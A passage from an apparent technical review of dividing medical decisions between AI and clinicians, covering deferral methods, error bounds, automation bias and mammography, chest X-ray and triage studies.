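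Σ *g*(*x*) over *S* + Σ *f*(*x*, *k*ₓ) over *T*, subject to Σ *k*ₓ ≤ *B*,

where *B* is the total effort available. In the version they tested, every case in *T* gets equal effort, and the AI takes the cases where the doctors' expected error exceeds its own by the most.

One study used photographs of the retina to detect diabetic retinopathy that needs a specialist's attention. Several doctors had graded each photograph separately, and a group of doctors had then discussed it and agreed on a reference grade. The error rate was about 5.5% for doctors alone, 4% for the AI alone and 3.5% when the two divided the work.

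The gain had two causes. The AI was better on average, but doctors were less likely to be wrong on about 5% of the photographs. Leaving a photograph to the AI also freed a doctor's reading for another photograph. With one reading available per photograph, automating half of the photographs allows two readings for each of the rest.

Raghu and colleagues divided the cases between doctors and the AI by training one small network to predict disagreement among doctors and another to predict the AI's errors. This division beat both doctors alone and the AI alone. Dividing the cases by a simple uncertainty score, *m*(1 − *m*) for a predicted probability *m*, did too, but by less. Ranking the photographs by the true difference in error rates between doctors and the AI did much better than either method, so better predictions could improve the results considerably.

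The plain score identified 35% of the photographs on which the AI made no errors, and the two networks identified 44%. These percentages were measured on the evaluation photographs and are not bounds. The 3.5% may also be slightly optimistic, because the researchers appear to have compared different splits on the same photographs.

### When more review makes the total worse

An ordinary risk-coverage curve leaves out referred cases, so a system can look best when it accepts almost nothing. Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, instead plot the total error of the AI and doctors together against coverage. The curve starts at the doctors' error rate, when they read everything, and ends at the AI's. A worthless uncertainty score gives a straight line between the two rates, and a good one gives a curve that dips below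 both.

They tested this on ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres. Tissue examination had established each diagnosis, and about 14 doctors had assessed each patient's images. Doctors made more errors on the cases where the AI was uncertain, but below a certain level of confidence the AI made more errors than the doctors did. At its best coverage (the share of cases the AI decides), every combined system had a lower total error than doctors alone or the AI alone. Referring more cases to doctors than this raised the total error.

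On patients from the same centres as the training data, the best coverage was about 60% with one kind of ensemble and 95% with temperature scaling. On images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, combined systems improved the F1 score, which weights sensitivity and PPV equally, by about 4% over either doctors or the AI alone, while doctors read only a quarter of the cases. Cases from new hospitals and machines generally needed more referrals, so a threshold chosen at the original centres may not suit them. The main test set had only 278 patients, and the researchers reported each model with whichever uncertainty score gave the lowest total error, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they are.

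### Choosing among several reviewers

If several clinicians are available, the system can also choose who reads a referred case. Bary and colleagues do this without training a new model. Their system accepts the AI's output if the conformal prediction set contains only one label. Otherwise it refers the case to the expert with the highest accuracy on past cases where both the true label and the expert's answer were in that set. A dermatologist with average overall accuracy could therefore receive a case where the set contains melanoma and mole, if they are the best at telling those two apart.

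The method was more accurate than the learning-to-defer methods with two of three networks on photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion. It used 840 labels per expert, while the others used 8,000. But the nine experts were simulated, with accuracies from 14% to 80%, so the test does not show how well the method would choose among real dermatologists.

The method also needs enough past answers for each combination of labels. It rated each simulated expert on 140 answers. If the seven diagnoses were equally common, at most about 40 of these would concern any one pair. An expert who got 34 of 40 answers right could have a true accuracy between 70% and 94%, so the system may often pick the wrong expert. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists two risks of such systems, among others: over-reliance on imperfect experts and unclear accountability when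 a model and a person share decisions.

### How a referral changes the reviewer's answer

Raghu, Konuk and their colleagues calculated the total error from answers that doctors had given separately from the AI. Their calculation assumes that a referral does not change how people read a case. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician decided on treatment for nine patients with acute respiratory failure, which can be caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or several of these at once.

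The first three patients came without AI. For the other six, one group saw all the AI's predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, which made up about 11% of those withheld. The results for these withheld predictions were:

| | No AI | AI prediction shown | AI prediction withheld, with message |
|---|---|---|---|
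| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The fall from 62% to 50% is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when it is wrong. Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to normal, but not missed treatments. The remaining gap in overall accuracy, 55% against 62%, was not statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was. For this condition, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

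Some clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the AI had found nothing, although they had to confirm beforehand that they understood it. They may also have focused on the causes whose predictions they could still see. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

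In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), 198 members of the public looked for animals in 80 wildlife photographs that an AI had referred to humans. They were right 58.4% of the time with no information about the AI and 61.9% when told only that it had deferred. The researchers suggest that the message made people concentrate harder.

Showing people the AI's answer lowered their accuracy overall. Compared with no information, a correct answer raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7 points. People and the AI tended to fail on the same photographs. Most people already agreed with the AI when it was right, so its answer could change few minds. People were close to guessing on the photographs it got wrong, which made them easier to mislead.

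The two experiments differ in their participants and tasks. The wildlife task had one yes-or-no question, while the clinicians judged three causes and saw predictions for only some of them. A hospital therefore has to measure its reviewers' errors with the messages and screens it will use. Both experiments suggest that it should hide the AI's answer on referred cases, at least until the reviewer has given an opinion. That may be unpopular, since most clinicians in the survey on AI prescribing wanted a summary of the options for ambiguous cases.

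Software can still use the AI's answer after the reviewer has decided. Nalisnick and colleagues analyse a method by Kerrigan and colleagues that combines the two with Bayes' rule:

P(*y* | both) = P(reviewer's answer | *y*) × P(*y* | AI) / sum of the same product over all labels.

Suppose the AI gives pneumonia a probability of 60%, and a radiologist with 90% sensitivity and specificity sees none. The combined probability of pneumonia is (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4), or 14%. The formula assumes that, for patients with the same diagnosis, the reviewer's answer does not depend on the AI's probabilities. If the AI and the reviewer both tend to make errors on the same images, as in the wildlife experiment, the result will be too confident.

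### Telling reviewers how reliable the AI is

Clinicians can trust an AI too much or too little. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini call these problems misuse and disuse, and describe them in systems that offer second opinions on a diagnosis. Better information about the AI's reliability might reduce both.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of information. In the study, 272 members of the public judged from personal details whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right in 32 of the 40 cases.

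| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| AI's answer and a statement that it is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| AI's answer and its confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| AI's answer, its overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working without AI. The statement about overall accuracy did not help significantly, probably because it was the same for every case and so could not indicate when to disagree with the AI.

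Information about individual cases can also mislead. The researchers chose eight of the AI's errors so that the AI looked unreliable in four and reliable in the other four. In the first four, compared with seeing the answer alone, seeing the AI's confidence score lowered people's odds of following the wrong answer by 39%, and seeing its accuracy on similar cases lowered them by 45%. In the other four, the odds were 2.8 and 1.9 times as high, respectively. The differences between the two kinds of information were not significant.

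*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) uses this study to make recommendations for physicians. Its abstract describes information about the AI's accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results do not support this, because participants followed the AI's confident errors more often with this information than without it. They were also not clinicians, and they learned after each case whether they had been right, which rarely happens in a hospital.

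In triage, a bin's observed error rate measures how accurate the AI was on similar cases. A screen could show the reviewer that the AI was wrong on 36% of past X-rays in this bin. No experiment here tested such a display on clinicians.

### Prevalence, fatigue and limited capacity

Sorting changes how common disease is among the cases that clinicians read. Suppose 50 of 1,000 X-rays show pneumonia, and the system accepts 800 as healthy, including 4 that do show pneumonia. Pneumonia is then present in 23% of the 200 referred X-rays and 0.5% of the accepted ones, compared with 5% overall.

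A radiologist with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would be wrong on about 5.3% of all the X-rays and 6.2% of the referred ones, only because disease is more common among the referred X-rays. A radiologist who finds disease in a quarter of cases may also start to call doubtful ones positive, which would reduce missed disease but cause more false alarms.

An audit of accepted cases could underestimate the AI's errors, because people searching images tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. An auditor here would see pneumonia in only one X-ray in 200. Mixing in some X-rays with known pneumonia would let the hospital measure how many of those the auditors miss.

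Fatigue could also raise the reviewers' error rate, because sorting removes the easy cases and leaves a continuous run of hard ones. If that rate rose from 10% to 13% in the opening example, the total error would rise from 2.8% to 3.4%. The experiments on reviewers were too short to measure this effect. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study saw nine cases in about 20 minutes, and the wildlife task took 20 to 30 minutes.

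Some versions of learning to defer limit how many cases the system may refer. Without a limit, a department that receives 200 referrals a day but can read only 150 will have 1,000 patients waiting after 20 days. If it relaxes the threshold to clear the queue, the old error bound no longer applies. It could instead calibrate a second threshold for busy days in advance. Referred cases may also take longer to read. If each takes twice as long as an average case, reviewing 20% of cases takes 40% of the time needed to read every case.

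### A bound on the whole system

A hospital can bound the total error directly. It runs a random sample of cases through the complete process, including review, and counts the wrong final answers, whoever gave them. Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues (2026), in *ConfTriage*, apply Hoeffding's inequality to this count. For *n* test cases and a fixed threshold, with probability at least 1 − δ,

total error ≤ (errors on accepted cases + errors on referred cases) / *n* + √[ln(1/δ) / (2*n*)].

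Their system uses a language model to judge from written descriptions whether lung nodules are malignant. It accepted 76.5% of cases and sent the rest to a second AI model, so no clinician took part. The final answers were wrong in 13.1% of cases. With 191 test cases and δ = 5%, the margin is 8.9 percentage points, which gives a bound of about 22%.

Islam and colleagues call this the tightest bound possible without assumptions about the distribution, but the Clopper-Pearson bound is tighter, at about 18% for 25 errors in 191 cases. They also chose the threshold using predictions that included the test cases, so it was not fixed in advance as the theorem requires.

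In the opening example, a test on 1,000 cases might find 8 errors among 800 accepted cases and 20 among 200 referred ones. The 95% Clopper-Pearson bound for 28 errors in 1,000 cases is 3.8%. Bounding the two groups separately and combining the results gives about 4.6%, even if the 80% coverage is known exactly. Separate bounds are still useful when the reviewers change, because the hospital then has to repeat only the test on referred cases.

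An error bound for the whole system needs more data than a bound for an accepted bin. For every referred case in the sample, the hospital needs an answer from a reviewer working under normal conditions, with the usual messages, time pressure and access to the patient's records. It also needs a reference label from another source, such as a biopsy or an expert panel, because the reviewer's answer cannot be used to check itself.

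The reviewers also have to be a fair sample of the clinicians who will do the work. If two radiologists read all 200 referred cases, their error rate may be a poor guide to another radiologist's. Each reader's errors may also be related, since someone who misreads one kind of shadow will probably do so again. The hospital should spread the cases over many of these clinicians, and recalculate the bound if the team or its instructions change.

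## Results of clinical studies

Nearly all clinical tests of routing by confidence use existing patient records. Researchers know each patient's diagnosis, and often the original doctor's reading, so they can calculate what would have happened if the AI had decided some cases and doctors the rest. The review is simulated because no doctor reads a case after the AI has referred it.

The largest studies are of mammography, because screening programmes keep images for years and later learn which women had cancer. In much of Europe, two radiologists read each exam and recall women with suspicious findings for further tests. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a normal result and before the next screening round.

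### Early mammography simulations

*Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* applied an AI system to 122,969 past exams from Norway's screening programme. The system scored each exam from 1 (low suspicion) to 10 (high suspicion). Double reading had found cancer in about 750 of the exams (0.61%).

| Exams treated as normal without a reading | Reduction in exams read | Cancers found | Women recalled |
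|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.61% | 3.2% |
| Scores 1 to 5 | 50% | 0.60% | 2.6% |
| Scores 1 to 9 | About 90% | 0.53% | 1.2% |

These rounded rates imply that exams scored 1 to 5 included about 12 of the cancers that radiologists had found, or 0.2 per 1,000 exams. Exams scored 6 to 9 included about 86 more, or about 1.7 per 1,000. If a hospital accepted scores 1 to 9 as one group, the average would be 0.9 per 1,000, even though the rate for scores 6 to 9 is about eight times the rate for scores 1 to 5.

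*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) sorted exams by the AI's certainty, rather than by suspicion as in the Norwegian simulation. The AI decided the exams it was certain about, whether normal or not, and radiologists read the rest.

CoDoC, a system Google researchers published in 2023, also took the clinicians' accuracy into account. It learns from past cases how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each level of the AI's score, then gives each new case to whichever was right more often at that level. On UK mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading with the same number of missed cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it lowered false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial AI systems. The tests again used past records. The later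 mammography studies described here mostly went back to sorting cases by the AI's output alone, which requires no record of the clinicians' past answers.

### AI that reads alone only when confident

Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center tested routing by uncertainty on 41,469 mammography exams of 15,522 Dutch women. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the results. The AI gave each exam a probability of cancer and an uncertainty score, the entropy for the most suspicious region. If the uncertainty was low, the AI alone decided whether to recall the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the exam. The researchers chose the thresholds using half of the women and tested them on the other half.

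| | Hybrid strategy | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Exams that radiologists read | 61.9% | 100% |
| Women recalled, per 1,000 exams | 23.6 | 23.9 |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 exams | 6.6 | 6.7 |

The AI was more accurate on exams with certain predictions (AUROC 0.96) than on those with uncertain predictions (0.87). Cancer was about equally common in both groups (9.8 and 8.6 per 1,000 exams), so the certain group did not consist only of obviously healthy women.

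From these figures, the AI would have decided about 7,900 exams in the test half, with about 77 cancers among them. Its sensitivity in this group was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for double reading, so the AI would have missed about 11 cancers and the radiologists about 9. Eleven misses in 7,900 exams is 1.4 per 1,000, with a 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound of about 2.3 per 1,000 if the exams are independent.

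Most of those 11 were probably interval cancers that radiologists had also missed, because RSNA shows only one cancer that the original screening found and the hybrid strategy would have missed. That cancer was a ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, in a 52-year-old woman. Only the second of two radiologists saw something suspicious, and arbitration led to a recall. The AI gave the exam a low probability of cancer and an uncertainty of 0.57, which counted as certain. Two other cancers that the AI alone would have missed had uncertainties of 0.86 and 0.98, so radiologists would have read those exams.

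The AI would have made 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist. Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggests that radiologists could also check the AI's recalls. That would add little work, about 4 or 5 exams per 1,000. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, so they would benefit less from automation. In an interview with AJMC (2025), Verboom expected somewhat different numbers in countries such as the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each exam.

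### Safe zones and the gray zone

*Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes Safety-Aware Receiver Operating Characteristic (SA-ROC), a method that starts from the reliability a hospital wants. Like conformal triage, it uses separate targets for PPV and NPV. It tries every score in a local dataset as a threshold, then puts high scores that meet the PPV target in a rule-in safe zone and low scores that meet the NPV target in a rule-out safe zone. Clinicians review the cases in the gray zone between them.

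Kim and colleagues summarise the gray zone by an area on the ROC curve:

Γ = (share of healthy patients above the rule-out threshold) × (share of sick patients below the rule-in threshold).

A smaller area means the model can decide more cases at the chosen reliability. The share of cases in the gray zone is more useful for planning staff, and the researchers also report it.

They compared two commercial mammography systems, both cleared by the FDA, on 1,000 past exams. Biopsy had confirmed cancer in 400, and long-term follow-up had shown the other 600 to be benign. With both targets at 100%, the results for the rule-out zone were:

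| | AI 1 | AI 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.928 | 0.882 |
| Exams in the rule-out zone | 167 (16.7%) | 290 (29.0%) |
| Share of the 600 benign exams ruled out | 28% | 48% |

The system with the lower AUROC could rule out 123 more exams (95% interval 87 to 150). The AUROC reflects all the scores, while a zone with no missed cancers ends at the lowest-scoring cancer, so one unusual cancer can shrink the zone a great deal. At targets below 95%, AI 1 had the smaller gray zone.

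The 290 error-free exams do not give a guaranteed bound on the NPV, because Kim and colleagues placed the threshold where the first error occurred. If they had fixed it beforehand, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the error rate would be 1.0%. They acknowledge that thresholds this strict depend on a few extreme scores and may be unstable, and they suggest adding conformal methods to obtain a guarantee.

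The data support a different guarantee. The threshold is the lowest score among 400 cancers. If future cancers are independent draws from the same population, then with 95% probability at most 1 − 0.05^(1/400), or 0.75%, of them will score below it. In a screening population with 7 cancers per 1,000 women, AI 2 could rule out about 480 of every 1,000 exams and would miss at most about one cancer per 19,000 women screened. This calculation holds only if the hospital picked the system in advance and its cancers and healthy women resemble those in the dataset. A dataset with 40% cancers may contain fewer faint early tumours than a screening programme does.

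Kim and colleagues also checked the original radiologists' decision on each exam. In the rule-in zone at the strictest target, the radiologists were right more than 98% of the time. They were least accurate in the rule-out zone, where the AI was surest that the risk was low. They had flagged many of these exams as suspicious although the women had no cancer.

An automatic "normal" for these exams could therefore spare women unnecessary recalls. This fits *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026), an analysis led by FDA researchers. It found that using AI to rule exams in or out can improve on the radiologist's results even when the AI is no more accurate overall, because the AI has to be better only on the exams it rules in or out.

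The frequency of such false alarms in ordinary screening is less clear. At the strictest target, the rule-out zone contains no cancers by construction, so any error a radiologist makes there is a false positive. The number of errors depends on how the researchers collected the benign exams, and false positives would be frequent if many of those women had come back for tests after a suspicious reading. In the Dutch programme, radiologists recalled only 24 women per 1,000, and according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, they made more errors on exams where the AI's predictions were uncertain.

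### Radiologists who see the zones

The same group presented a reader study at the RSNA conference that ended on December 3, 2026, and Hall (2026) reports the results in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*. In this study, the zones indicated when radiologists should rely on the AI's answer and when they should use their own judgement, rather than determining who read an exam.

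| | No AI | Standard AI | AI with zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95.0% |
| NPV | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

Hall's summary gives the last sensitivity as 93%. Specificity, PPV and AUROC did not differ significantly between the AI readings and the unassisted ones.

The gain in sensitivity is very large, and the study tested real radiologists, which few other studies have done. But without AI, a third of the exams that radiologists called normal showed cancer, so the test set must have contained a far higher proportion of cancers than a screening clinic sees. An NPV of 94.6% would be alarmingly low in ordinary screening, where more than 99% of women do not have cancer. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, called for larger reader studies and for validation in varied screening populations.

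### Emergency triage with a "don't know" answer

Abdulai, Storm and Ehrlich (2025), in *I don't know*, predicted at emergency department triage where patients would go next, for example into a hospital bed or home. They used 560,486 adult visits to three hospitals and tested the model on a random sample of 56,000. Conformal prediction added the answer "don't know" for uncertain cases:

| Confidence setting | "Don't know" | Sensitivity on the rest | Specificity on the rest |
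|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 0% | 72% | 94% |
| 60% | 4.9% | 74% | 95% |
| 90% | 34.5% | 88% | 99% |

At 90% confidence, the model answered for about 36,700 of the 56,000 patients and left 19,300 to staff. It still missed 12% of the positive cases among those it answered. If positive means admission and a quarter of the patients it answered for needed it, the model would miss 30 admissions and raise 7 or 8 false alarms per 1,000 answers. Without abstention, it would miss 70 admissions and raise 45 false alarms for the same mix of patients.

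As with other prediction sets, 90% coverage does not limit the error rate among sets that contain a single answer. The test visits were a random sample from the same hospitals and years, so the study cannot show whether the results would hold as patients and admission practices change.

### Chest X-rays with abstention for each finding

A chest X-ray can show several conditions at once, and a model may be sure about one and unsure about another. Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, computed a separate entropy for an enlarged heart, fluid around the lung, fluid in the lung (oedema) and consolidation. They calibrated a threshold for each. The table gives the range over the four findings in three public collections:

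| Collection | Predictions withheld | Change in AUROC, in points |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.9% to 3.0% | +0.1 to +0.5 |
| PadChest | 15.0% to 36.0% | −0.4 to +3.2 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 25.2% to 45.7% | −5.3 to +2.2 |

On the NIH images, the AUROC fell for three of the four findings even though the model withheld more than a quarter of its predictions. For consolidation, it withheld 43% and the AUROC dropped from 73.3% to 68.0%. The researchers attribute these drops to a difference between the datasets. On MIMIC-CXR, most entropy thresholds were 0.69, close to the maximum of 0.693, so the model withheld a prediction only if its probability was between about 46% and 54%. The gains there were small and required almost no review, but most errors remained.

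The preprint's rule for whole images was also lenient. It accepted an image if the model was confident about at least one finding, so it could accept an image with an uncertain lung reading because the model was confident that the heart was not enlarged.

A revised version appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. According to Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, this version refers single findings to a specialist. At 70% coverage on the NIH images, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose by 0.07 to 0.09, which reduced balanced error by 25% to 36%. The researchers reported gains of 0.04 to 0.09 in their summary of an earlier revision, listed in Ecosyste.ms' *cxr-selective-rejection* (2026).

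Yesil's figures imply a balanced error (the average of the error rates for sick and healthy patients) of roughly 0.25 to 0.28 before abstention. With a radiologist reading 30% of the findings, the model's balanced error on the rest would still be roughly 0.16 to 0.21. Abstention improved a weak classifier but did not make it accurate enough to work alone.

### Predicting events from health records

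Death within a week of a hospital note is rare, so a model can miss every death and still have a low error rate. For rare events like this, the number of missed events per 1,000 accepted patients is a better measure than the error rate.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, trained language models to predict five outcomes from hospital notes. Their method adds two penalties to ordinary training. One grows when the model is confident and wrong. The other pulls each patient's predicted risk towards the event rate among patients with similar notes, most strongly where outcomes in that group are mixed. The table shows the area under the risk-coverage curve:

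| Outcome | Ordinary training | Ensemble | CURA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Death within 30 days | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.009 |
| Death in hospital | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| Intensive care for more than a day | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.040 |
| Discharge within 12 hours | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.006 |

For death within 30 days, errors averaged over all coverages fell from 24 to 9 per 1,000 accepted patients. But this average gives equal weight to a false alarm and a missed death. Ordinary training in this study gave extra weight to the rare events, which tends to produce many false alarms. The second penalty pulls predictions back towards the true rates, so much of the improvement may come from fewer false alarms. Wang and colleagues also report less false reassurance for high-risk patients, which is closer to what a hospital needs to know. For the last three outcomes,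 the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.64, so their low average error rates mostly reflect how rare the events were.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga Lopez, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested models that identify several conditions at once in intensive care patients. They found that deferring the uncertain predictions could worsen performance on the rest.

### Deciding which agent diagnoses to review

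A clinical agent is a language model that takes a patient's history, orders tests and proposes a diagnosis over many steps. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied an agent built on a small model that a hospital could run on its own computers. When the agent is ready to submit a diagnosis, the system hides the diagnosis and the reasoning behind it. It then asks the same model to rate, on a five-level scale, whether the collected evidence is enough to support any diagnosis. The score is the average level, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each level and corrected for its tendency to choose some levels regardless of the evidence.

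The agent diagnosed 84.0% of 551 acute cases correctly. In the half with the highest scores, 98.9% of diagnoses were right, with only 3 of the 88 errors. Using token probabilities to choose the accepted half gave only 89.8%. Running the whole consultation five times and checking for agreement also gave 98.9%, but took about five times as much computing.

Qiu and colleagues let the agent accept cases at a given hospital only if the lower 95% Wilson bound on the share of correct diagnoses among accepted calibration cases is at least 95%. If a single consultation does not meet this threshold, the system tries five consultations, and if those do not meet it either, clinicians review every case.

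For 599 patients with acute abdominal pain, the system accepted half of the agent's diagnoses, and 96.7% of these were correct after a single consultation. This is above the target, but the lower Wilson bound for 290 correct diagnoses in 300 is only about 94.5%. With five consultations, 99.0% were correct. In a collection that covered many specialties, the agent was right in only 48.2% of cases, and the system sent every case to clinicians. It also sent them all the liver tumour records with missing imaging.

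In these experiments, the system wrongly approved automatic acceptance at most 3.5% of the time in the groups that needed full review. The exact Clopper-Pearson bound would be safer than the Wilson bound but would require slightly larger calibration sets. All the cases came from benchmarks or existing records, and no clinicians reviewed the referred half.

### What a low error rate costs in coverage

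The studies measure different errors, so the table is only a rough comparison:

| Study | Share accepted | Errors among accepted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Verboom and colleagues, mammography | 38% | About 1.4 missed cancers per 1,000 exams |
| Kim and colleagues, mammography | 17% or 29% ruled out | No missed cancers, by choice of threshold |
| Abdulai and colleagues, emergency triage | 65.5% | 12% of positive and 1% of negative cases |
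| *Scientific Reports* study, chest X-rays | 70% | Balanced error of about 16% to 21% |
| Qiu and colleagues, acute diagnosis | 50% | 1.1% |

*Bayesian deep learning with selective inference for uncertainty-aware breast ultrasound classification*, a smaller study, reports a similar pattern, with 93.2% accuracy on 117 test images and 97.3% on the 73 its model accepted. Two of those 73 were wrong, which gives a 95% upper bound of 8.4% on the error rate for accepted images. Across the studies, systems usually had to refer between a third and two thirds of cases to reach a low error rate, and referral helped more when the model was better to begin with.

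In screening, a high NPV can make the trade-off look better than it is. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes AI software that classed 58.2% of ordinary mammograms as low risk with an NPV of about 99.8% to 99.9%. If 7 women in 1,000 have cancer, calling every exam normal gives an NPV of 99.3%. Per 1,000 women, the 582 low-risk exams would contain about 1.2 of the 7 cancers (one in six) at an NPV of 99.8%, and about 0.6 (one in twelve) at 99.9%.

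None of the studies in the table gives a guaranteed bound on errors among accepted cases. The emergency model's guarantee applies to prediction sets, and the agent's test uses an approximate bound. Conformal triage and StratCP control errors among selected patients, but researchers tested them on past records too.

### Trials and products without a clinician's reading

The prospective evidence comes from mammography systems that sort exams by cancer risk rather than by uncertainty. The results are still relevant because a low-risk group is similar to a bin of confident negative predictions.

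The closest test of automatic "normal" results is a trial in Córdoba, Spain, with 31,301 women. According to Cancer.fr, the French cancer institute's site, it compared standard double reading with a strategy in which AI removed low-risk exams and helped two radiologists read the others. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) identifies the software as Transpara, the company's own product. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that AI excluded two thirds of exams. Cancer detection rose by 15% and recalls by nearly 15%, while the positive predictive value stayed about the same.

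The researchers applied both strategies to every woman, so radiologists also read the exams that the AI had excluded. This made the trial safe, because no woman depended on the AI's answer alone, and it let the researchers count cancers that the AI alone would have missed. The higher detection rate must come from the exams that radiologists read with AI help, since excluding an exam cannot detect a cancer. Cancers that both strategies missed will appear only as interval cancers.

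A larger randomised trial, with 105,934 participants, has followed women long enough to count interval cancers. HealthDay's *AI Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading. The AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists read each exam, so every woman still had at least one human reader. At the 12 German sites in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, two radiologists read each exam. Both studies support using AI to assist or reduce double reading, but neither tests what happens when nobody reads the accepted exams.

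ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report chest X-rays without a clinician when it is highly confident that they are normal. Plesner and colleagues tested it in 2023 on past X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It would have automatically reported 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 7.8% of all the X-rays. It also classed 10 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays as normal, including one with a critical finding.

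The software's sensitivity was 99.1%, compared with 72.3% for the radiologists, but 10 of its 130 automatic reports would have been wrong (7.7%, with a 95% upper bound of about 13%). Of these hospital patients, 72% had an abnormal X-ray. If only 30% did, and the software's accuracy on normal and on abnormal X-rays stayed the same, about 1.4% of its automatic reports would be wrong.
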